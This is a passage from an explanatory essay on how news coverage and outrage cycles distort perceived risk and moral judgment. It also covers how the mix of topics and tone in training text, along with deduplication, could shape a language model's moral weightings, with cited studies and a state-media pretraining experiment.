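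Pachur ranked the causes in each study by actual deaths, by media coverage and by participants' estimates, and put all three rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference between a cause's media rank and its actual rank measures the distortion in coverage, and the distortion in participants' estimates is calculated the same way. The media over-represented dramatic causes relative to quiet ones in all three countries, by an average of 0.26. In participants' estimates, the corresponding difference was only 0.03, and the range of plausible values included zero.

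People overestimated dramatic causes in the original American data, but not in either of the later studies. Across all three, the results were about seven times as likely under the hypothesis that people treat dramatic and quiet causes alike as under the hypothesis that they don't.

The number of cases that participants could recall from their own social circles predicted their estimates much better. Once Pachur accounted for this and the actual death rates, media coverage predicted the estimates only in the original study. Pachur's explanation is that people keep track of where a remembered case came from, rely on the people they know and discount cases from the media. That would be a sensible strategy, because participants' social circles matched the real ranking of causes of death better than the media did in all three studies.

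The evidence that people discount news reports is indirect, since it comes from correlations and nobody observed participants disregarding a news story. It also doesn't show whether a language model, which has no social circle of its own, can discount news reports by some other means.

Comparing ranks can also miss some errors, because someone who believes that homicide kills three times as many people as it does may still rank it correctly. A threefold overestimate is enough to reverse the health department's choice between its two programmes.

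Pachur also looked at eight more datasets that had estimates but no measure of coverage. Most did not support the classic finding, but the combined result was inconclusive. When Pachur replaced the two categories with ratings of how dramatic each cause seemed, there was a small tendency to overestimate the more dramatic causes. So coverage may still distort people's estimates a little, but far less than the coverage itself is distorted.

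### Importance, frequency and severity

As Pachur points out, the paper's findings are compatible with agenda-setting, because the media can change how concerned people are without changing their estimates. If the county's newspaper ran a month of stories about shootings, a resident could move violence from sixth to second place among local problems, still give the same estimate of the number of homicides, and think a killing exactly as wrong as before. The experiments give decent support for the change in priorities, but the evidence for a change in estimates is weak and mixed.

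None of these studies measured how wrong people think a single killing is. Agenda-setting research mostly covers public problems such as inflation or pollution, and seldom wrongs or victims. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes how the field broadened from the prominence of issues to their attributes, meaning the features of an issue or candidate that coverage emphasises. Emphasis on the victim's suffering or the killer's cruelty could plausibly affect a moral judgment. But a study of which features people associate with homicide would not show how many deaths from heart disease they would accept to prevent one homicide.

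The priming experiments and the relief decisions are closer to moral weighting, because both concern how much something counts when people make a choice or an overall judgment. In both cases, coverage seemed to change the weight without any sign that people had the facts wrong. If the same is true of the people who write training text, that text could contain accurate death tolls but many demands for action on homicide and very few on heart disease, and accurate mortality figures could not correct what a model learned from those demands.

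## Do outrage cycles make wrongs seem worse or more ordinary?

An outrage cycle is a rapid rise and fall in condemnation as an event spreads through news and social media. Suppose somebody shoots a shopkeeper in the health department's county. The story fills the local news for a week, thousands of people condemn the killer online, and then people stop discussing it. This cycle could affect a model's severity judgments in either direction. Posts from the peak may condemn the shooting more harshly than most residents would, and a model that learned from them might overrate its severity. But people who see the same report many times tend to judge the wrong slightly less harshly, and a model might learn that leniency from what they write.

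### The issue-attention cycle

Anthony Downs, an American economist, described a slower rise and fall in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), an essay about public attention to domestic problems in the United States. Downs called it the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages:

1. The problem already exists and may alarm specialists, but most people pay it little attention.
2. A dramatic event or series of events alarms the public, which is also confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
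3. People realise how much a solution would cost, including what some groups would have to give up.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged or bored, or feel threatened by the solution. By then another problem is often entering the second stage.
5. The problem gets much less attention, with occasional revivals, although agencies and programmes set up at the peak often survive.

Downs observed that conditions are often worse in the first stage of the cycle than at the height of public concern, much as Funkhouser found for the 1960s. Downs did not expect every problem to go through the cycle. The problems most likely to do so hurt a minority of people, arise from arrangements that benefit many others, and lack the drama to hold attention for long. Homicide is dramatic enough to stay in the news for decades, so the cycle fits individual killings and scandals better than homicide in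 general. Critics have also objected that five stages are too many and that Downs neglected the ways attention can last.

A language model learns from text written at every stage of an outrage cycle, but far more of that text comes from the peak than from the years before and after. If 90 of the 100 articles about an abuse date from the month of the scandal, the model mostly learns how people wrote about it when they were alarmed.

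### Why outrage spreads online

The psychologist William Brady and his collaborators have produced much of the research on this question. For *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (2017), Brady, Wills and colleagues collected 563,312 Twitter posts about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They used existing lists of moral words and emotional words, and classed any word on both lists, such as "hate", as moral-emotional. They then estimated how the number of shares varied with a post's wording, controlling for features such as whether the post had a picture and how many followers its author had.

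Each additional moral-emotional word went with about 20% more shares on average. Words that were only moral made little or no difference, and words that were only emotional had smaller effects, or none in the case of gun control. But the results varied a lot once Brady and colleagues separated positive from negative words:

| Topic | Any moral-emotional word | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
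| Gun control | +19% | +19% | +9% (borderline) |
| Same-sex marriage | +17% | −13% | +92% |
| Climate change | +24% | +31% | +3% (not significant) |

Outrage therefore helped posts spread in two of the three debates but hindered them in the third, same-sex marriage, where celebration did much better. Most posts about same-sex marriage at the time were positive. Angry words went with more sharing on climate change and less on same-sex marriage. Only sadness had a consistent effect, reducing sharing on all three topics. That could matter when comparing homicide with heart disease, because people are more likely to write about a death from heart disease with sadness than with anger.

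Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced these results from the original data, then applied the same method to six other sets of tweets. Before they adjusted for other features of the posts, moral-emotional words predicted more sharing in only two sets, on COVID-19 and on the Mueller report into Russian interference in the 2016 US election. After adjustment, only the Mueller result remained. In the other four sets, the words had no significant effect or predicted less sharing. One of these four covered the #MeToo movement against sexual abuse, where much of the discussion condemned particular wrongdoers.

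They also tested a deliberately absurd rival theory, that people share posts because they contain the letters X, Y and Z. The number of these letters predicted more sharing in four of the six sets, and in five of the six it was a better predictor than the number of moral-emotional words alone. Perhaps longer posts, which contain more of every letter, attract more shares. A sample of this size can easily produce a strong correlation that has nothing to do with why people share posts.

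Brady, Rathje and colleagues replied with new data in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (2025). They repeated the original study on 849,266 posts, following a preregistered plan, and found 15% more shares for each moral-emotional word. They also combined 27 studies from five laboratories, covering 4.8 million posts, and estimated an average increase of 12%, with a plausible range from 6% to 19%. This is good evidence against the charge that the pattern appears only in a few chosen topics, although an average of 12% is compatible with no effect on some topics. It is weaker evidence against the X, Y and Z objection, because the replication observed what people shared without changing what anybody wrote. A topic that makes people furious may lead them to use more moral-emotional words and to share more, even if the words themselves have no effect on sharing.

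Experiments suggest that approval encourages people to express outrage. In *How Social Learning Amplifies Moral Outrage Expression in Online Social Networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) trained software to recognise outrage and ran it on 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. They estimated that when an outraged post earned someone twice their usual number of likes and shares, that person would express 2 to 3% more outrage the next day. In two further experiments, 240 participants in total chose posts to publish on an imitation of Twitter, and they learned to choose outraged posts when those brought them more likes. The daily effect is small, but somebody who posts for years gets this encouragement many times.

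Readers overestimate the anger behind what they read. *Overperception of Moral Outrage in Online Social Networks Inflates Beliefs about Intergroup Hostility* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2023) reports studies in which Twitter users were asked, soon after posting about politics, how outraged they had felt. Other people then judged their outrage from the posts, and consistently thought they were angrier than they had reported. The error was larger among people who used social media more to learn about politics. In follow-up experiments, overestimating individuals' outrage led participants to overestimate the whole group's outrage too.

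Wide sharing may also make a danger seem greater. *Virality on social media intensifies moral panics, according to new study* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) reports on eight studies in which virality amplified perceived threats to society and led people to express more outrage.

Together, these studies make it likely that social media posts express more outrage than their writers feel, and much more than people who never post feel. The evidence for this is stronger than the evidence for any particular cause. A model trained on such posts would learn to predict strong condemnation. It might also learn to overestimate how angry people are, as readers do, because many posts are replies, and people who think everyone is furious may write accordingly.

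### Repeated reports of the same wrong

*The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) reports seven experiments on how people judge a wrong they have read about before. The 3,301 participants, who included people of 55 nationalities, rated many kinds of wrong, including business misconduct, the sharing of fake news and everyday bad behaviour. They judged a wrong as less unethical, and less deserving of punishment, if they had already read the same description of it.

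In these experiments, participants read one wrong after another without interruption and rated them only minutes after first reading them. Pillai, Fazio and Effron, in *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, tried to match more closely how people encounter news in daily life. For 15 days in 2021, they sent American adults five text messages a day, each with a headline about wrongdoing by an unnamed company, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. To encourage participants to read the headlines, they paid them a few cents for each reply rating how interesting the headline was.

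On the sixteenth day, 607 participants rated 16 false headlines on a scale from 0 to 100. Eight were new to them, and they had already received the other eight. They saw each repeated headline 2, 4, 8 or 16 times, including in the final survey. The researchers rotated the headlines between groups of participants, so the repeated ones did not simply describe milder wrongs.

Participants rated the repeated wrongs 1.4 points less unethical than the new ones, at about 79 compared with 81. The standardised effect was 0.12, and psychologists usually call even 0.2 small. It was about half the size of the effect in Effron's laboratory experiments with similar headlines. Nobody came to think the wrongs were acceptable. But the effect survived delays, distractions and other messages, and it appeared even with wrongs as blatant as slapping a baby for crying.

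Each additional repetition had a smaller effect. Ratings fell by 0.8 points for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of the number of views, or about half a point each time the number of views doubled. Ratings were therefore about 2.2 points lower after sixteen views than after one. If the same formula held far beyond the range that Pillai and colleagues tested, someone would need to see a report more than 500 times for the rating to fall by five points.

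Repetition also made the false headlines seem truer. People rated repeated headlines 51 out of 100 on average, compared with 47 for new ones. If people judge real wrongs more harshly than invented ones, this should have worked against the moral repetition effect. It didn't seem to, but the analysis of how the two effects were related was exploratory and its result uncertain.

### News from several sources

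Participants in these experiments saw the same report repeatedly, with no sign of how many outlets or people had passed it on. In a real outrage cycle, readers can see that many outlets are covering a story and that many people are angry about it. *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation* (Brady and Effron, 2025) proposed that repetition makes a wrong seem less serious by dulling readers' feelings, but that repetition from different sources also makes it seem more serious by suggesting that it is infamous. The overall result depends on which effect is stronger.

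They tested this in five experiments with 3,939 participants, who rated corporate wrongs that they had or hadn't already met from several sources. The online supplement to *Affective And Cognitive Underpinnings of Moral Condemnation* describes two of them in detail. In one, participants saw up to three headlines about each wrong, each from a different news outlet. In the other, they saw the same headline in posts by different social media users. The table compares the results with those of the text-message experiment:

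| What participants saw | Number of people | New wrongs | Repeated wrongs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same headline by text message | 607 | 80.9 | 79.4 | −1.4 |
| Headlines from different outlets | 1,003 | 70.5 | 68.7 | −1.9 |
| The same headline from different users | 807 | 75.7 | 72.6 | −3.1 |

In the two supplementary experiments, repetition from several sources still made wrongs seem slightly less unethical, with standardised effects of 0.11 and 0.15. The researchers had expected the effect to shrink when participants imagined that their ratings would appear on social media. It was larger in that condition, at 3.9 points compared with 2.3, although this difference could be due to chance.

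The theory predicts a smaller effect when the reports come from several sources. The effect was smaller in the new experiments than in two comparable earlier ones, but the difference only just reached statistical significance. The evidence is also uneven. The earlier experiments gave no information about who had shared the headline and found a reduction of 3.1 points, and the experiment with different social media users found practically the same reduction.

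In a further, more persuasive experiment, Brady and Effron told participants that each repeated wrong had drawn more than a million negative reactions. Repetition still dulled participants' feelings, but it no longer lowered their condemnation. The reported reactions seem to have offset the effect of duller feelings on judgment. A scandal that reaches millions of people may therefore barely change how wrong a typical reader thinks the act is, even while the amount of angry text about it grows enormously.

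### Whether a model could get used to a wrong

The main explanation for the moral repetition effect is that anger fades. In the text-message experiment, participants felt less angry about the repeated wrongs, and those who felt less angry judged them less harshly. Lower anger accounted for about one point of the 1.4-point drop. This part of the analysis is correlational, so it can't prove that lower anger caused the milder judgments. But Effron also found better evidence for this explanation, because the effect disappeared when participants followed an instruction to judge by reason instead of emotion.

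The explanation does not carry over easily to a language model, because learning to predict text doesn't require a feeling that wears off with exposure. Training on a document many times most directly makes the model better at predicting that document. So the human experiments give little reason to expect that a model would become more lenient about a shooting just because its training text contained a hundred reports of it.

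Two other processes do not depend on anger. First, participants in the text-message experiment found repeated wrongs less unusual, which accounted for about a quarter of a point of the drop. A model could similarly treat wrongs that appear often in text as common and therefore less serious, though Effron's earlier experiments gave only mixed support for this explanation in people. Second, the inference from infamy would push a model the opposite way. Condemnation by thousands of people is some evidence that an act is bad, and a model could pick up this evidence without having any feelings about the act. The process that most reliably softens people's judgments does depend on anger, so it is the one a model is least likely to share.

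A model could still learn the leniency from people who have become used to a wrong, without becoming used to it itself. Suppose the county has thirty shootings in a year. The first leads to a vigil and a furious editorial, and the thirtieth gets two paragraphs with the time, the street and the victim's age. If reporters and residents have become used to shootings, they will describe them in flatter language, and a model trained on that language might treat a shooting as routine.

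It is hard to judge how strong this effect could be. The experiments measured ratings, not writing, and a drop of one to three points in a rating might not visibly change how people write about a wrong. The people who have become used to a wrong may also be the least likely to post about it, which would leave the discussion to those who are still angry. The text would then express more outrage even as the average resident felt less. News reports are less affected by this problem, because a reporter has to write up the thirtieth shooting whether or not it still shocks anyone.

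The experiments also used repeated reports of one wrong, while most crime coverage reports many different wrongs. Reading about one killing ten times may make someone less angry about that killing, but that doesn't mean reading about ten different killings makes murder seem less serious. Most of the headlines were also about companies, and people's views on murder are probably firmer than their views on how a cosmetics company tests its products.

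Outrage cycles could therefore make a model rate wrongs as either worse or milder. A model trained mainly on posts from the first days of scandals might rate a shooting as worse than people do on reflection, while one trained mainly on routine crime reports might rate it as milder. Homicide could have the same coverage ratio in both sets of text, so an evaluator can't predict the direction from the ratio alone.

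The effect on the health department's budget is even harder to predict, because a model's judgments of severity don't necessarily determine its trade-offs. Thirty matter-of-fact reports of shootings could teach a model to describe a killing in milder terms and also to bring up gun violence whenever someone asks about the county's problems. That model might rate each homicide as slightly less terrible than residents do and still recommend more money for preventing homicides.

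## How could the frequency of coverage become a moral weighting in a model?

A language model trained on years of news will learn that newspapers write more about murder than about heart disease, but training on text does not automatically turn that knowledge into a moral weighting.

During pretraining, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure applies a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.1 for a probability of 90% and about 2.3 for a probability of 10%, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. Over many similar passages, the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If 80 out of 100 editorials that begin in the same way go on to condemn what happened, the best prediction is an 80% chance of condemnation.

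How often people write about a subject affects how likely a model is to bring it up. But the model predicts each word from the words before it, so once a user has named the subject, the model's judgment depends mainly on what people say about it, whether they say it in a thousand articles or a million.

### How often an issue appears and what people say about it

Suppose a training text contains 1,000 documents about harms, 900 on issue A and 100 on issue B. On each issue, 80% of the documents condemn the harm and the rest defend or excuse it. A model that reproduces these proportions raises A nine times as often as B when asked an open question about harms. When asked about either issue by name, it condemns the harm 80% of the time, even though the text contains 720 condemnations of A and only 80 of B.

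Now suppose that 30% of the cases of each harm are shocking and 70% are ordinary. Writers condemn 95% of the shocking cases and 45% of the ordinary ones, so if outlets reported both kinds in proportion, writers would condemn either harm in 60% of documents. If outlets report B this way but report only the shocking cases of A, writers condemn A in 95% of documents and B in 60%. A model that matches this text judges a typical case of A much more harshly than a typical case of B, although the two harms are equally bad. This shift doesn't depend on the amount of coverage and would be the same with 100 documents on each harm.

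A detailed description of an ordinary case of A from the user might not solve the problem. The text contains no such cases, so the model has to extrapolate from shocking cases of A or ordinary cases of B. Its chance of condemning the case could be anywhere between 45% and 95%.

Some evidence from real training text suggests that content matters in this way. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from the training text of three families of open models and classified the documents' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. For each issue they calculated the balance of positions as (S − O)/(S + O), where S is the number of documents that support the policy and O the number that oppose it. They then asked the models about the same issues. The models' positions had an average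 correlation of 0.88 with the balance in the text.

Applied to condemnation in the invented example, the same formula gives 0.6 for both issues when the tone is equal, and 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B when outlets report only shocking cases of A. The formula divides by the number of documents, so it gives the same result for 900 documents as for 100. The correlations therefore support the idea that models follow the balance of opinion on an issue, but they can't show whether the amount of text has a separate effect. Each correlation also rests on only eight issues, one of the seven correlations was not statistically significant, and nobody changed the text to test whether the model would change with it.

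Real models also don't match text as closely as the model in the example. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) found that they often give the same answer when many are valid, such as the monarch when someone asks for a random popular butterfly. It also traced this bias through the training of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Most of the bias that remained when the question was reworded was already there after pretraining.

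This tendency would exaggerate differences in attention. Developers can make a model's answers more predictable with a setting that, at one common value, squares each probability and rescales the results. That turns a nine-to-one preference for raising A into 81 to one, and a model that always gave its most likely answer would never mention B. But it would condemn both harms every time, since 95% and 60% are both more than half, so an evaluator who asked only whether each harm is wrong would see no difference between them.

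### Other ways that coverage could change a judgment

Selective tone is the most direct way for coverage to become a model's judgment of severity, and news values such as surprise make selective tone likely. Coverage could also affect that judgment through copying, scarcity and prominence.

Copying changes the balance of coverage when outlets copy some kinds of article more than others. Suppose outlets publish 100 original articles about A, and 80 of them condemn it. Each condemning article comes from a news agency and appears on ten websites, while each of the others appears on one. The web then contains 820 articles about A, and 98% of them condemn it, even though no writer has become harsher. If outlets copied both kinds of article equally often, the share would stay at 80%.

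When a model has few documents on an issue, it relies more on what it has learned about similar cases. A statistician with little data on one hospital would estimate its death rate partly from other hospitals, and a model that generalises well should do something similar. Suppose the model's general knowledge of similar harms counts for as much as 20 documents, half of which condemn the harm. If 720 of the 900 documents on A condemn it, the model's estimate of the rate of condemnation is 730/920, or 79%. If eight of the ten documents on a rarely covered issue condemn it, the estimate is 18/30, or 60%. Both harms are condemned in 80% of their documents, but the model judges the rarely covered one more leniently. If writers condemned similar harms 95% of the time, the estimate for the rare issue would be 90%, so scarce coverage can also make a judgment harsher.

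Any large collection of text mentions heart disease often, so this would hardly affect the health department's choice. It could matter a great deal for a rare disease, or for a massacre in a country that English-language outlets seldom mention.

A model could treat prominence as a sign of importance when it has to make a trade-off. Charity evaluators such as GiveWell and some health economists publish explicit weights, but most writers discuss one harm at a time and never say how many deaths from heart disease equal one homicide. A model asked to divide a budget between preventing the two may therefore rely on indirect signs of importance, such as how often people demand action, how angry they are and how much space a subject gets. The volume of coverage is less likely to distort a model's judgments of single harms, because people have written directly about how wrong each one is.

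### How much news is in training text

Most open training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of more than 300 billion web pages. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) took 200 billion tokens from this archive, after removing duplicates and obvious junk, and used automatic classifiers to label each page by topic and format. They also measured how two popular quality filters changed the mix of topics and formats. FineWeb-Edu keeps pages with high educational value, and DCLM-fasttext keeps pages that resemble a reference set made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

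| Share of tokens | Before quality filtering | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| News from organisations | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Topic: crime and law | 3.1% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| Topic: health | 6.5% | 14.3% | 7.6% |

News is therefore a small part of this text, and either filter makes it smaller. Health gets twice as much text as crime and law before filtering and more than six times as much after the educational filter, whereas homicide and terrorism dominated the coverage that Our World in Data measured. Health is a very broad topic, and so is crime and law, so these figures don't give a coverage ratio for homicide or heart disease. But they suggest that a model sees much more medical writing than a newspaper reader does. *Can Performant LLMs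 Be Ethical?* (2025) reports a similar imbalance among the largest websites that opt out of AI crawling, where ten news sites held about one billion tokens and nine medical sites held about ten billion.

However, medical writing may affect a model's factual knowledge more than its moral weightings. A page about cholesterol explains how to lower it and rarely argues that the county should spend more on heart patients, while reports of shootings often come with demands that somebody act. Crime coverage could therefore make up a small share of the text but a much larger share of its moral language.

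Estimates of how much training text is news depend heavily on what researchers count. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) found that news sites supplied nearly 40% of the tokens from the largest websites in C4, an older training collection, although fewer than 1% of the ChatGPT queries it examined concerned news. Ceron and colleagues found that politically slanted articles from 94 of the most visited American news outlets made up only about 1.3% of the documents in Olmo 3's main training text. The 9% figure is the most useful here because it covers all kinds of news from sites of all sizes.

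The sources of that news are also changing. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) checked the crawling rules of 3,668 news outlets and found that 34% barred OpenAI's crawler, including 58% of politically neutral outlets, 20% of left-leaning ones and 4% of right-leaning ones. If developers respect these rules, the news left for training will be more partisan and perhaps angrier. Some of the news also comes from state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb, a widely used training collection.

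Social media may contribute less than its size suggests. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that Common Crawl leaves out pages that require a login, which excludes a lot of social media. Outrage on those platforms would reach a model mainly through articles that quote it and the comment sections and forums that the crawler can read. Companies that own a social network or buy its data may train on far more social media text.

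### What removing duplicates changes

Developers remove most copied text before training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how its developers started with 38.7 billion web documents and deleted exact copies, which left 12.8 billion. They then looked for near-copies, such as the same article on several sites with different headers and footers, and kept only the most recent version. Finally, they cut long passages that recurred across documents. They ended up with 9.7 billion documents, a quarter of the original number.

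Removing duplicates would undo most of the effect of copying in the invented example. The 800 copies of condemning articles would shrink back to 80, and the share of condemnation would fall from 98% to 80%. But an article that another outlet has rewritten in its own words can remain in the data, as can thirty reports of thirty different shootings. Removing duplicates therefore doesn't correct the skew in what journalists choose to write about.

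Although the developers regarded a high number of copies as a weak sign of quality, they removed the copies and then repeated documents that their own quality classifier scored highly. Web pages made up 76% of the final mix and academic documents nearly 14%. The developers chose the proportions by training many small models on different mixes and testing their skills, including science, mathematics and code. Their criteria did not include whether the mix covered each harm in proportion to its scale.

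### Metacognitive myopia

Even if repetition and weak sources remain in the text, a model could learn to discount them. Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, argue that models don't. They borrow the term metacognitive myopia from research on people, who can be quite accurate in using the information in front of them while ignoring where it came from and how far to trust it. The theory attributes this to a lack of two abilities, monitoring one's own reasoning and correcting it. It predicts five kinds of error in language models:

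- giving weight to invalid sources
- treating repeated information as additional evidence
- neglecting base rates, or how common things are overall
- preferring whatever appears more often
- applying general patterns to individual cases they don't fit

Scholten and colleagues illustrate the error about repetition with a question on military spending. Between them, three collections of text contain four different arguments for raising it and six against, and six for cutting it and four against. Counting each argument once favours a cut. But all three collections include the four arguments for an increase, while most of the arguments against it appear in only one. Counting every appearance gives 12 for an increase and 10 against, and 10 for a cut and 12 against, which reverses the conclusion even though there are no new arguments.

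In another of their examples, voters in an election have twice as much information, both good and bad, about the governing party as about the opposition. A model that counts associations favours the government when asked for each party's advantages, and the opposition when asked for each party's disadvantages. A model with this problem might name homicide both when asked which problem harms the county most and when asked where prevention has achieved most, only because its training text covers homicide more. A stable moral view would not produce that pattern, so asking the question both ways could help separate a real weighting from familiarity.

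Scholten and colleagues support the theory with worked examples and existing findings, not new experiments. They assume that a model treats everything it trains on as true by default, which is doubtful because predicting text well requires keeping track of sources. A tabloid and a medical journal continue the same opening sentence differently, and a model that has learned the difference has the information it needs to discount the tabloid. But it might not use that information when a health department asks a question without mentioning any source.

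Pachur's results suggest that people do some of this discounting themselves. For models, the most relevant evidence comes from research on reporting bias.

### What research on reporting bias suggests

Reporting bias is people's tendency to write about the unusual and leave out the ordinary. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) demonstrated it with counts from about a trillion words of web text, in which "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" only 0.7 million. A program that used these counts to estimate how often each act occurs would rank murder as more common than breathing.

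They also compared crashes in the United States in 2006 with mentions of crashes in the same web text:

| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions in text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The text covers many years and countries, so the last column is only a rough comparison. But the gap between aeroplanes and motorcycles is far too large for that to explain.

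Gordon and Van Durme suggest that people leave out what their readers already know, but report more about what they value, even when it is unsurprising. A report on a forest fire mentions the people who died and usually ignores the chipmunks. This second tendency complicates the case against using frequency as a guide to importance. If writers mention human deaths more than animal deaths because they care more about people, then a model that ignored frequency would lose moral information. But frequency also reflects surprise. Murder gets more coverage than heart disease partly because people think killing is especially wrong and partly because heart disease is ordinary, and a model can't separate these reasons using the count alone.

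Early language models reproduced the bias, at least for colours. People write "green banana" more often than "yellow banana", because they seldom mention that a banana is yellow. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that text generally mentions an object's colour less often when the object has one typical colour. RoBERTa, a small model from 2019, ranked green as the most likely colour of most bananas.

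*Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested whether larger models were better at matching human judgments of the typical colours of 521 objects. Picking the colour that most often came before an object's name in Google Books was right 36% of the time, and the best earlier small models scored between 32% and 38%. The largest version of Google's PaLM, given five examples, scored 65%. On objects with a single typical colour, the word-count method scored 44%, PaLM 81% and the largest GPT-3 model 82%. In the five-example tests, the answers from the small versions of both models were closer to the word counts than to human judgments, while those from the largest versions were closer to human judgments.

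This is evidence against any theory in which a model just repeats the most frequent association. Larger models may have learned the ordinary facts from indirect clues. Gordon and Van Durme give the example "Both my legs hurt", which implies, without stating it, that people normally have two legs. The models Liu and colleagues tested are very old, and newer ones should do at least as well on questions like these.

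Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied models that learn from images and their captions. People who write captions rarely count objects, say where one thing is relative to another, mention what is absent or describe what happened before and after. In one collection of two billion captions, only about 0.1% contained useful information about spatial position. Open models that developers had not trained on data requiring these skills scored an average of 54 points below humans when tested on them. Asking annotators for the missing information solved the problem, whereas more data, larger models and captions translated from other languages did not.

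The two results are compatible if scale helps a model find information that is scattered or implicit in text, but can't supply what people consistently leave out. The number of deaths from heart disease is easy to find, so a current model should not rank homicide as the more common cause of death. Comparisons between harms are much more like the details that captions leave out. A model could piece some of them together from health economics, court awards or moral philosophy, all of which probably appear in its training text. But people agree on the correct colour of a banana and often disagree about moral trade-offs, so a model's success with bananas is only weak evidence that it will weigh harms well.

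### What the effect would look like

If frequency of coverage does affect moral weightings, models should show several patterns. These predictions are inferences from the processes described above, not findings.

1. **Models raise heavily covered issues first.** Asked openly about a county's problems, a model should mention homicide earlier and more often than its share of deaths would justify, and perhaps more often than its share of the training text would. This prediction has the best support, because it follows directly from text prediction.

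2. **Models give more weight to groups that get more coverage.** The effect should be larger in trade-offs than in judgments of a single harm. Even a weak relationship could matter. Coverage elasticity is the percentage change in a moral weighting that goes with a 1% change in the coverage ratio. Homicide received about 340 times as many articles per death as heart disease or cancer, so an elasticity of just 0.19 would be enough for a model to count one homicide as three deaths from disease.

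3. **Models judge rarely covered cases by their category.** A model's verdicts on two little-known conflicts should resemble each other more than informed people's verdicts do, and should change more when the question adds detail. Depending on the category, the model could be too harsh or too lenient.

4. **Models favour vivid victims.** Stories about a named person tend to include suffering, blame and an appeal for help, while statistics often appear without any of these. A model that has learned this pattern should give more to the person in the story than to an equally needy group in a table.

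5. **Models' judgments stay close to the last peak of coverage before their training text ends.** A model whose text stops in the middle of a scandal should judge that kind of wrong more harshly than one whose text stops a year later. The effect may be small, because training text covers many years. Olmo 3's web text, for example, came from 104 separate crawls, the last of them in December 2024, so earlier peaks would also influence its judgments.

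A model might also give more weight to an issue that gets less coverage, because the people who write about a neglected problem are often those who care most about it. In the invented example, campaigners might write nearly all of the 100 documents on B, and 95% of them might condemn the harm, compared with 80% for A. A model that matched this text would judge B more harshly than A. Some campaigners would also complain about the neglect itself. Our World in Data's comparison of deaths and news coverage is on the open web, and a model that has learned from it and similar articles may answer the health department by pointing out that heart disease gets too little attention.

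Post-training could push in the same direction. Reviewers may reward answers that cite death rates or treat all lives as equal, and developers may write such principles down. Tice and colleagues saw a reversal of this kind in a model they trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI systems.

Both influences could affect a model at once. It might overweight homicide because of crime reporting and overweight malaria because most people who write about malaria want more money spent on it. Across many subjects, the average relationship between coverage and weighting could then be close to zero even though many individual weightings were wrong.

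## Does changing the training text change a model's judgments?

The most direct way to test whether coverage affects a model's judgments is to change its training text and ask the same questions again. Nobody seems to have done this with news about homicide and heart disease. The closest experiments used Chinese state media and writing about animal welfare.

### State media in Chinese training text

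Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, asked whether governments that control the media also influence language models. They first compared two sets of Chinese articles with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training collection drawn from Common Crawl. One set held 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to scripts from the central government. The other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users the ideas of Xi Jinping.

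Waight and colleagues counted two documents as a match if they shared enough of their five-word sequences. Even among the weakest matches, one research assistant who checked a sample thought 86% of the pairs involved copying, and another thought 95% did. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. The researchers put this at about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia, but that figure compares copied text on any website with pages on Wikipedia's own site. When they looked for text copied from Wikipedia in the same way, state media had 12 times as many matches.

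The share was much higher among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, where between 3% and 24% matched. These figures matter more than the overall 1.64%, because a model's answer about a leader depends mainly on text about that leader.

Filtering would not easily remove this material. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. CulturaX's developers had already removed duplicates, but most of the matching documents copied only part of an article.

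Companies don't publish what their models train on, so Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models had memorised state media. They gave each model the first halves of 1,000 distinctive 20-word phrases. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them nearly word for word, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of other Chinese web pages.

### An experiment with three kinds of Chinese text

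To test cause and effect, Waight and colleagues used continued pretraining, in which an existing model trains on further text. They chose Llama 2 13b, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They trained separate copies of it on three sets of documents:

- scripted news articles
- unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, with the same mix of broad topics, years and lengths as the scripted ones
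- general Chinese web pages of similar length, without any that closely resembled the state media collections

Each copy trained on 64,000 passages of up to 512 tokens. After every 6,400 passages, the researchers saved a version and fine-tuned it on about 6,700 mostly English examples of instructions and answers. They then asked it in Chinese 144 questions about China. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from the base model, which had the same fine-tuning but no extra Chinese text, and chose the answer that was more favourable to the Chinese government.

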